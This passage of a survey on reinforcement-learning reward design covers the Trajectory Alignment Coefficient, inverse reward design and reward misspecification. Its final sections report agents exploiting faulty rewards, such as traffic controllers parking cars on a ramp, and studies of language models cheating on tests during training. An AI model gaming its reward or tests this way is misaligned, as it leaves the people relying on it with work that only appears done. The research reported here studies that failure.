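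Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy once further repairs stop changing it. One assumption is that each round finds the best policy for the current reward, which PPO may not do in the time allowed. Longer training could then lead to behaviour that no preference had covered. This would explain the insulin result, though they don't test this explanation.

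It is unclear why new agents trained successfully on these rewards but often failed on those of McKinney and colleagues. The handwritten reward may have helped, because it gives some guidance in every state, including those a new agent visits first. The comparisons with a reference policy may also have helped by adding examples of different behaviour. But the tasks and algorithms also differed, and the repair study used only three seeds. Both studies simulated the preferences and retrained with the algorithm that had produced the reward. Neither tried training a more powerful algorithm on a learned reward, which McKinney and colleagues mention as one reason to want such a reward.

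## Choosing rewards by how they rank behaviour

Testing a reward by training a new agent on it is slow, and the result depends on the learner. A designer can also check, without any training, whether the reward ranks recorded behaviour in the right order. EPIC distance needs no training, but it requires a trustworthy reference reward, which a designer with a new task doesn't have. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), a check that requires only a person's ranking of the behaviour.

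### Computing the coefficient

A trajectory is the record of one run. A stakeholder, someone who knows what the agent should do, compares several trajectories and says which are better. The designer then calculates each trajectory's return under a candidate reward and discount factor, which gives a second ranking. TAC is Kendall's τ between the two rankings, in the version that corrects for ties:

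$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

As with C and D in the gridworld comparison, P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the stakeholder's ranking.

In the corridor example, changing the discount factor alone changes the score. The agent earns 0.5 per step at the near end, nothing on the way, and 1 per step at the far end, nine steps away. Suppose the stakeholder wants the agent at the far end as soon as possible and ranks four endless runs in this order, best first:

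| Trajectory | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.95 | Return at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the far end | 91.4 | 12.6 | 0.67 |
| Dawdles on the way, arrives after 18 steps | 83.5 | 7.9 | 0.09 |
| Stays at the near end | 50 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Stops halfway for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TAC** | **1** | **0.67** | **0.33** |

At γ = 0.95, staying earns more than dawdling, so one of the six pairs is reversed and TAC is (5 − 1)/6. At γ = 0.8, staying earns more than either walk, so two pairs are reversed and TAC is (4 − 2)/6. The designer can calculate all three scores from the same recordings and ranking.

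A valid reward can have a TAC below 1. With a reward of 1 per step at the far end and 0 everywhere else, the last two trajectories tie, and TAC is 5/√30, or about 0.91, at all three discount factors.

Stakeholders can also rank gambles. In an example from the paper, a driving reward gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes in one trip out of ten has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, but most people would prefer the parked car. One of the six pairs is therefore reversed, which gives a TAC of 0.67. Safe driving comes first in both rankings, so testing only the best policy would not reveal the fault.

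### Changes that leave the score the same

Under certain conditions, multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant or potential-based shaping to it, doesn't change its TAC. Over an endless trajectory, shaping only subtracts the starting state's potential from the return, so trajectories with the same start keep their order. If two trajectories start in different states, some choice of the potential function Φ will reverse their order. The stakeholder should therefore compare only trajectories with the same start.

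The proofs assume that runs never end. In a run of 200 steps at γ = 0.99, shaping also adds 13% of the final state's potential to the return, which could reverse the ranking of two trajectories with similar returns. If runs differ in length, adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking too. This change is appropriate because the constant can also change which policy is best.

Without these properties, equivalent rewards could get different scores. But scale, offsets and shaping also affect how easily an agent learns, and TAC doesn't help in choosing them.

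### Choosing without a training run

Trial and error favours whichever reward works best with the designer's own learner. Calculating TAC does not involve a learner, so a designer who chooses by TAC cannot fit the choice to PPO or to a particular learning rate. A learner can still influence the choice indirectly, because the recordings often come from trained or partly trained agents.

Skipping the training run also saves time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) have a language model write rewards for a racing game and use TAC to discard the worst before training. Full training takes about ten days on a graphics card and a dozen game consoles. Even the shortened runs used during the search, a fifth as long, take about two days per candidate, while calculating TAC from stored recordings takes very little computation.

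Their version of TAC compares the average reward per step, so it doesn't depend on the discount factor γ. In the corridor, it would rank walking above staying at any γ, so it would miss the problem at γ = 0.8. The filter also can't help in the first round, because the preferences come from comparing agents trained in earlier rounds.

### Eleven practitioners choose between rewards

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested whether TAC helps people choose rewards. Eleven practitioners each had a session of about 90 minutes, using the four-by-four Hungry Thirsty gridworld. They saw 12 trajectories that the researchers had ranked by the task metric, but the ranking was presented as a domain expert's.

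Participants then picked the better of two rewards four times in each of three conditions. In the control condition, they saw the two rewards and could review the ranked videos. In the second condition, they also saw each reward's TAC, and in the third, they also saw a plot of where the rankings differed.

| | Rewards only | With TAC | With TAC and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reward chosen | 65% | 93% | 95% |
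| Workload, from 1 (low) to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The percentages are consistent with 29, 41 and 42 correct choices out of 44. Both improvements over the control condition were statistically significant (p = 0.01 and 0.006), as were the reductions in workload (p = 0.003 and 0.02). The time savings were not significant after correction for multiple tests, and they exclude the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. Nine of the 11 participants (82%) found the information in one of the TAC conditions the most useful, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 48% to 98%.

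The choices were also fairly easy. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward ended with fewer than two sated steps per episode, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one. In all 12 pairs, the better reward assigned the lower number to being hungry but not thirsty. A participant who knew to look for this could have chosen correctly every time without TAC, and three participants made no mistakes in the control condition. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well TAC separates two decent rewards.

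The recordings all came from an easy layout, with food and water in adjacent corners, so they don't directly test whether a reward is also valid when food and water are in opposite corners. In the 2023 practitioner study, 11 of the 30 rewards were valid in the first layout but not the second.

### Tuning the reward for a moon landing

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested TAC on a harder task. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. They could revise their weights freely but did not train any agents. Five participants saw each clip's return under their current weights, and the other six also saw the TAC. The researchers then trained SAC five times on each participant's final reward and tested the resulting policies on 125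 landings.

On average, 63% of landings succeeded with rewards tuned using TAC (standard error 18 percentage points), compared with 20% for rewards tuned without it (standard error 20 points). The reported p-value of 0.042 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.08. Four of the five participants without TAC had no successful landings, while the fifth had 99%, so one more successful participant in that group would have changed the result a lot. Workload was lower with TAC (2.81 compared with 4.07, two-sided p of about 0.04). But tuning was still laborious, with an average of 44 revisions with TAC and 50 without.

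The results for individual rewards are more informative about TAC itself. These are some of them, along with the reward that comes with the environment:

| Reward | TAC | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned without TAC | 0.68 | 0% |
| Tuned without TAC | 0.61 | 0% |
| Tuned with TAC | 0.62 | 100% |
| Tuned with TAC, rewards only a safe landing | 0.73 | 17% |
| Tuned with TAC | 0.81 | 99% |
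| Default reward | 0.62 | 100% |

The rank correlation between TAC and success is about 0.5 across all 11 participants' rewards, with a p-value near 0.05. The three rewards with a TAC below 0.5 all failed completely, while success for those above 0.6 ranged from 0% to 100%. A low TAC therefore looks like a useful warning, but a high one doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn from the reward.

The reward with 17% success gives 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It ranks the clips better than the default reward does, but it is sparse, so an untrained agent has little to learn from.

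### Learning weights that raise TAC

The researchers also had a program learn the weights by maximising agreement with the preferences. TAC itself changes only when two trajectories swap places, so it has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which averages the following over all pairs:

$$y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1-G_2)\big)$$

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second, and G₁ and G₂ are the returns. As α grows, the average approaches TAC, provided there are no ties. Because tanh flattens at large differences, a pair whose returns strongly contradict the person's label has little influence on the weights. This helps if the label was a mistake, whereas the standard method for learning from preferences keeps adjusting the weights to fit such a pair.

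Ten rewards learned with Soft-TAC for Lunar Lander had TACs from 0.81 to 0.88, well above the default reward's 0.62. But SAC agents trained on them landed successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 100% for agents trained on the default reward. Agents trained on rewards learned by the standard method landed successfully in 50% of attempts, which is not significantly different from the Soft-TAC result.

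The default reward may do better because it guides the agent more strongly. It gives progress towards the pad as much weight as the landing bonus, while the ten learned rewards all give it less than half as much. The default's TAC may also be lower because of pairs that hardly matter for landing. When both clips showed a failure, the expert preferred a quick crash to a long hover before an inevitable crash, and an agent can land well without learning that preference.

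In Gran Turismo, the researchers learned one weight for fast driving, which applied to the reward for progress along the track. Soft-TAC and the standard method produced rewards with almost the same TAC, 0.97 and 0.965, but the average laps were 271 and 278 seconds. For timid driving, the Soft-TAC rewards had a TAC of about −0.27, so they disagreed with more preferences than they matched. The agents still drove timidly, averaging 1.0 collisions compared with 4.4 for the default reward. The researchers learned only two weights in that experiment, and the fixed weights may still have ranked faster drives higher.

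### Behaviour missing from the recordings

TAC only measures how well a reward ranks the behaviours someone recorded. Suppose the goal is six squares away and an invalid reward gives +1 for each step towards it. One recorded agent reaches the goal, one stops after four steps, one stops after two, and one never moves. Their undiscounted returns are 6, 4, 2 and 0. If the stakeholder ranks them in the same order, TAC is a perfect 1. A fifth agent that steps back and forth for 20 moves would earn 10. If that agent is included and the stakeholder ranks it last, TAC falls to 0.2.

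More recordings from the same source may not help. In the gridworld, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* calculated the TAC of 54 rewards from different numbers of trajectories. The average rank correlation with scores from 1,200 trajectories was 0.83 for scores from 12 trajectories and 0.98 for scores from 100. This suggests that 12 trajectories represent the collection fairly well. But the whole collection came from the same kind of partly trained agent, and a stronger agent may do something that isn't in it. The paper recommends recording qualitatively different behaviours, for instance by using agents trained on different rewards or human demonstrations.

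In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) design a reward without recorded runs. They use language models to propose features, such as the share of a population in critical condition during a pandemic, and to roughly estimate the range of each feature's total over a run. They then draw random totals from these ranges to describe pairs of imagined runs, ask which run in each pair is better, and fit the feature weights to the answers. The comparisons can therefore include outcomes that no agent has produced, some of them physically impossible, but they can't cover anything the proposed features leave out.

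They do use recordings to evaluate the finished rewards, by calculating TAC against a known true reward on 500 trajectories. These come from successive stages of training a policy on the true reward. A high TAC on these trajectories doesn't rule out an exploit, because an agent trained on the learned reward could behave in ways they don't include.

### Errors in the ranking

The stakeholder may also rank behaviour wrongly. If each comparison is reversed by mistake with probability e, independently and without ties, the expected score is

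$$(1-2e)\times\text{TAC}$$

If a random 10% of comparisons are mistaken, a perfect reward scores 0.8 on average, and a reward that deserves 0.5 scores 0.4. Random mistakes therefore bring the scores closer together but don't change their expected order. Consistent mistakes are worse because they can change the order. Someone watching a video of a robot scratching a patient's arm may not notice that it is pressing dangerously hard, and their comparisons would then favour a reward that allows this.

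The gridworld study could not measure the effect of such mistakes, because its ranking came directly from the task metric. The moon-landing study used real human judgments, but they all came from one member of the research team.

### Tests with more than one algorithm

The gridworld study trained agents with Q-learning and two similar algorithms, SARSA and Expected SARSA, to determine which reward in each pair was better. Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in the next state, SARSA uses the Q-value of the action the agent takes next, and Expected SARSA uses an average over the possible actions. The study ran each algorithm ten times at each of 18 settings, which made 540 agents per reward, all at γ = 0.99.

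The better reward in each pair was therefore better on average over 54 learners, a broader test than most in this field. But the paper reports only averages over all three algorithms, so it doesn't show whether any pair had a crossover. The averages also include many failures. One of the better rewards averaged 33 sated steps with a standard deviation of 43, which is about what would result if 37% of the agents had 90 sated steps and the rest had none.

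The follow-up used only SAC for Lunar Lander and a variant of SAC for Gran Turismo. But it did test a change of environment, using rewards learned from drives on one track to train agents on another. On the second track, agents trained with the Soft-TAC reward drove slightly faster laps than those trained with the default reward (135.9 seconds compared with 136.3).

Neither study compared TAC with ordinary trial and error, since participants in the control conditions couldn't train agents either. It is therefore still unknown whether rewards chosen using TAC carry over to a new algorithm better than rewards tuned by trial and error.

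## What a tuned reward says about its designer's intent

In a preference check, someone who knows what they want tests a reward function against it. Someone who finds a reward function in a paper or code repository must instead work out what its designer wanted, perhaps because they plan to use it to train a different agent. Researchers disagree about whether a reward function should reveal its designer's intent at all.

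### Specification or instrument

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. This treats the reward as a specification, and the best argument for doing so is that a specification stays useful when everything else changes. Anyone can see the purpose of the robot arm's plain 0-or-1 reward from the formula, and a better algorithm may later find a way of pressing that the designer never thought of.

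Many learners, however, make no progress with such a reward. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto ignore their own advice in the same book. To make an agent called Dyna-Q+ explore, they replace the reward r with r + κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried an action and κ sets the size of the bonus. This looks like a minor departure from the advice, because the problem they want to solve still has the reward r and the bonus is part of the algorithm.

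Singh and colleagues and Sorg and colleagues, who studied which reward works best for a limited agent, treat the reward as a tool. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates reward design to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe. A sales commission is one such incentive. People don't read it as a statement of the company's purpose, or call it faulty because it would motivate a different sales team badly. By the same reasoning, a reward isn't faulty because it depends on the learner. Sorg's bonus for untried actions, for example, suited an agent that couldn't plan far ahead.

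This argument is convincing as long as the designer's goal is recorded somewhere other than in the reward. It always was in those experiments, because the researchers scored every agent by a separate measure. A practitioner who publishes only the tuned reward leaves the goal unstated.

Booth and colleagues therefore propose defining the reward twice, as researchers already can with the discount factor. The problem reward would state the problem, while the training reward would be a hyperparameter that the designer may tune like a learning rate. For the arm, the problem reward would be the plain 0 or 1, and the training reward could include any penalties and bonuses that help PPO. Someone who switches to another algorithm retunes the training reward but still compares results by the problem reward. This gives both camps most of what they want, and it is hard to see a good reason not to publish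 the problem reward when a designer can write one.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a more formal reason to be cautious about treating a training reward as a specification. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Suppose someone wants three rooms cleaned and values each equally. A robot that earns 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never earns more by cleaning fewer rooms, so its reward function and the person's are not hackable. If it earns 1 for the attic alone, it earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, so the two functions are hackable.

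They prove that over all policies, including partly random ones, two rewards can avoid such a conflict only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Leaving out a detail is therefore almost never completely safe. Potential-based shaping passes this test when its conditions hold, but rewards with ordinary shaping terms generally fail it.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as "auxiliaries to policy learning" rather than specifications to optimise. They recommend using such a reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy itself. Their theorem covers handwritten rewards too, so the advice seems to apply to tuned ones. But their definition is very strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no learner would ever find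 either policy. They also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

### Inverse reward design

Most published rewards don't come with a separate statement of the problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence about the true one. In that paper, the reward departs from the goal because the designer makes mistakes, whereas in Singh and Sorg's work it does so because the agent is limited.

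In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for those two terrains and checks that it works on a map with both. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalize, so if it follows the reward literally, it drives straight into the lava.

Inverse reward design describes each trajectory ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass and on lava. A reward is a list of weights w, and a trajectory earns the weighted sum wᵀφ(ξ). Write w* for the true weights, w̃ for the weights the designer wrote, and M̃ for the environment the designer had in mind. The central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a reward to the extent that the behaviour it produces in M̃ scores well on the true reward:

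$$P(\tilde w \mid w^{*},\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big),\qquad \xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)$$

The agent model π gives the probability of each trajectory when the agent trains or plans with w̃. The number β describes the designer's skill. The designer picks a reward at random when β = 0 and almost always picks one of the best rewards when β is high.

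Bayes' rule turns this likelihood around. If φ̃ is the average list of features that results from w̃, the probability of a candidate w for the true weights is

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad Z(w)=\int \exp\!\big(\beta\,w^{\top}\phi_v\big)\,dv$$

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before seeing the written reward. Z(w) adds up how well every other reward v the designer could have written would score under w, where φ_v is the average list of features that v produces. Without this correction, a w that gives high scores to all behaviour would look likely whatever the designer wrote. Calculating Z exactly requires working out the behaviour for every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One method samples a limited number of alternatives. Another treats the behaviour under w̃ as if the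 designer had demonstrated it β times.

In Alice's test map, no trajectory touches lava, so the lava feature is always zero and the lava weight has no effect on the likelihood or on Z. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward. If it started out thinking that the weight could equally well be −10, 0 or +10, it still does. What it does next depends on the planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of plausible weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

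$$\xi^{*}=\arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_{w}\;w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

Suppose a shortcut across two squares of lava saves four steps, each of which lowers the robot's reward by 1. In the worst case the lava lowers it by 20, so the robot takes the longer route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps with 5% lava. The robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when its observations were 50 raw numbers per square, none of which stood for lava. It did much worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labeled it as the target. Another drawback is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

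### Putting the designer's learner into the likelihood

The likelihood depends on π, the model of how the agent behaves with a given reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects a nearly optimal planner. They mention other agent models as future work, mainly to handle more complex environments.

Someone who tunes by trial and error doesn't see nearly optimal behaviour. They see what their own learner does after, say, a million steps, and they keep the reward if they like the result. It follows that the designer's learner A belongs in the likelihood:

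$$P(R\mid w,\tilde M,A)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score of }A(R)\text{ in }\tilde M\text{ under }w\big]\Big)$$

This is an inference from their definition, which allows any agent model. They didn't test it, and Booth and colleagues don't propose it, though they do say their findings support inverse reward design.

The reward that participant P23 submitted for the Hungry Thirsty grid, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], shows how much the agent model can matter. When the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. Suppose a reader knows nothing about the task and considers only two hypotheses: the designer wants the agent to eat, or wants it never to be thirsty.

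By a rough calculation from the rules of the grid, an agent that only drinks is free of thirst for about 182 of 200 steps and never eats. An agent that goes back and forth between food and water is free of thirst for about 117 steps and eats on about 45. Give the better behaviour under each hypothesis a score of 1:

| Behaviour | Score if the designer wants eating | Score if the designer wants no thirst |
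|---|---|---|
| Drinks forever | 0 | 1 |
| Goes back and forth | 1 | 0.64 |

Assume that β is 3, that the hypotheses start out equally likely, and that half the rewards the designer could have written lead to each behaviour. The likelihood of choosing a reward that leads to drinking is then e⁰/(e⁰ + e³), or 0.05, if the designer wants eating. The other likelihoods follow in the same way:

| What the reader assumes the designer saw | Likelihood if the designer wants eating | Likelihood if the designer wants no thirst | Probability that the designer wants eating |
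|---|---|---|---|
| The best policy, which drinks forever | 0.05 | 0.75 | 6% |
| An agent that ate | 0.95 | 0.25 | 79% |

So the same four numbers can be strong evidence against the true purpose or fairly good evidence for it. Changing the invented β would change the percentages, but not whether the numbers are evidence for or against that purpose in each case.

Booth and colleagues don't report what P23 saw. If P23 saw the agent eat, the learner may have stopped short of the best policy, or P23 may have tested the reward in an easy layout, which the notebook often supplied. With food three steps away, the best policy includes eating, and the same calculation with exact optimisation gives a 73% probability that the designer wants eating. The original method can already represent this if the reader knows which layouts the designer used. For P23, the layout seems at least as plausible an explanation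 as the learner.

The rejected candidates matter too, because Z(w) compares the chosen reward with all the others the designer could have written, while a designer who tried four rewards compared only those four. If all four led to an agent that ate, the choice between them is no evidence of whether the designer wanted eating or an absence of thirst. If one led to eating and the other three to drinking, and the designer kept the one that led to eating, the probability in the example rises from 79% to 90%. A log of the tuning runs would also save most of the computation, because without it the reader would have to train an agent on every alternative.

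### Valid rewards and biased designers

A reader can sometimes recover a reward's purpose without knowing the learner it was tuned to. In the gridworld search, the reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] came first at the standard settings but not at any of the other settings tested, so its lead depended on the learner. But it is the task metric, rescaled and shifted, so its best policy is to eat as much as possible, which is what the designer intended. The reader can't tell from the formula whether the reward will train their own agent. A reward can overfit to a learner or mislead readers about its purpose without doing both.

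To explain why a designer did not choose the simplest reward, a reader still has to consider the learner. With exact optimisation, the plain 0-or-1 reward would work perfectly for the robot arm. If the designer adds a penalty for distance from the button, a reader who assumes exact optimisation may conclude that the designer cares where the gripper is. But the actual learner never presses the button under the plain reward. Once the likelihood accounts for this, it explains the penalty without assuming that the designer cares about the gripper's position.

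Neither version of the likelihood handles systematic mistakes well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers err at random and leave biased errors to future work. Most practitioners in the gridworld study shared one such bias, the habit of rating states. Their reward numbers may be better evidence of their intent than the behaviour those numbers produce. But ratings can also mislead. P25 rated avoiding thirst above avoiding hunger, which mixes the goal with the means of reaching it, and only someone who knows the rules of the grid can separate the two.

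### When the task metric is wrong or missing

Defining the reward twice requires a correct statement of the problem, which sometimes nobody can write. Booth and colleagues note that even a designer with a clear metric may be unable to turn it into a reward for each step.

A separate metric can also be wrong. For example, a robot can score well on the walking reward that comes with HumanoidBench by hopping backwards. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 for whether a robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 for whether it had moved naturally. If natural movement is part of the goal and two colleagues disagree about what looks natural, there may be no single intent for a formula to capture.

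Describing the goal in more detail doesn't seem to solve this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a language model an extremely detailed description of the reward they had in mind and asked it to write the function. The result was often no closer to that reward than when they gave no description. They had more success with preferences between pairs of imagined outcomes. Each pair differed in at most two features, so each choice concerned a clear trade-off. They didn't train a policy while specifying the reward, so its weights can't be compensating for how a particular algorithm learns.

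*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also sets weights from preferences, but first has the designer list the fundamental objectives and the measurable outcomes that represent them. A reader could then trace each term in the finished reward back to an objective.

An explicit metric can still be wrong, but other people can check it, for instance by watching a robot that scores well on it. If one formula has to both state the goal and train the learner, nobody can tell whether an odd term is a mistake about the goal or was added to help the algorithm learn. The objection is therefore a good reason to publish a metric together with its known gaps, rather than withhold it.

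### Faults that a stronger optimiser exposes

A designer who judges a reward by how a weak learner behaves under it may be relying on the learner's weakness. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran experiments on this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each, and scored the agents with what they took to be the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

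In one task, a program controls some of the cars that merge onto a highway. The true reward penalises long commutes, and the faulty one rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. As a made-up example, if one car merges and all 20 cars then drive at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If that car stays on the ramp and the other 19 drive at 25, the average rises to 23.75, even though the stopped car's commute never ends.

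A reader who calculated the best policy for the average-speed reward would conclude that the designer wanted to keep cars off the highway. Knowing that the designer had used a small network would lead the reader to a more sensible conclusion. Here, too, the behaviour the designer saw, rather than the best policy, reveals the intent.

For five of the nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell as networks grew, and for four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. In most cases the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated across runs, and more so early in training than at the end, so good early results gave little warning. Skalse and colleagues also warn that simple behaviour that is truly good may appear early and lead people to trust a reward that later fails.

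The results are less general than they seem. Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only for a patient who cares most about cost. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure because Pan and colleagues included political cost in the true reward. The other three failures come from the traffic simulator. In an Atari game, larger networks did better on both rewards, although some agents exploited a bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level.

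*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) formalises the argument for language models trained on human preferences, treating the reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious component. Training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and a smaller λ means more aggressive optimisation. As an invented example, suppose 99% of a model's outputs are good and receive a reward of 0.7, while 1% are worthless but receive a reward of 1. At λ = 1, training raises the worthless share to 1.3%, which a designer could easily miss. At λ = 0.05, it raises that share to 80%.

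Newer experiments with language models partly support this. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through reinforcement learning. When the models began to cheat, the true reward stopped rising for two of them and fell for the other two. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained further by reinforcement learning, cheated much more than DeepSeek-V3 did. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives the rates as 13.9% for R1-Zero and 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, but describes the comparison as only suggestive because it covers one family of models.

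Other results suggest the opposite. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests for each program, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests, but the more capable models passed more of the hidden ones. However, giving an agent more steps to improve its program did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results, and widened it in several settings. The gap isn't a pure measure of cheating, since ordinary bugs also cause programs to fail hidden tests.

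These findings are compatible if "stronger" can mean either more optimisation against the same faulty score, which tends to make the fault matter more, or a more capable language model, which may understand the written instructions better and do what the user meant. The walking robots and gridworld agents had no written instructions, only the reward, so greater capability could only help them get more reward. The older warning probably still holds for tuned rewards of this kind. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) goes further and suggests that the usual constraints become less reliable as optimisers become more capable, but its evidence is a collection of anecdotes, which can't show how often such failures happen.

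### What to publish with a reward

To recover the purpose of a published reward, a reader needs more than the formula:

- The task metric, or a description in words if there is no formula, together with anything the designer knows it leaves out.
- The discount factor that defines the problem and the one used in training, along with the rules for when an episode ends.
- Which terms state the goal and which only help the agent learn, and whether the latter are potential-based.
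- The algorithm, its settings, the size of its networks and the length of training, including any clipping or rescaling of rewards by the software.
- The environments in which the designer tested the reward. A weight on something that never occurred there, like Alice's lava, carries no information.
- The rewards the designer tried and rejected, with their scores and the reason for each change.
- Recordings of the behaviour that persuaded the designer to stop.
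- The source of any terms or weights copied from earlier work, since someone else may have tuned them for another learner.

Most of this is already on the designer's computer by the time tuning ends, except the reasons for each change, which nobody can reconstruct from the training logs. P23 submitted the kind of reward that P23 had warned against, and a reader would learn more from one sentence explaining why than from the whole Bayesian calculation.
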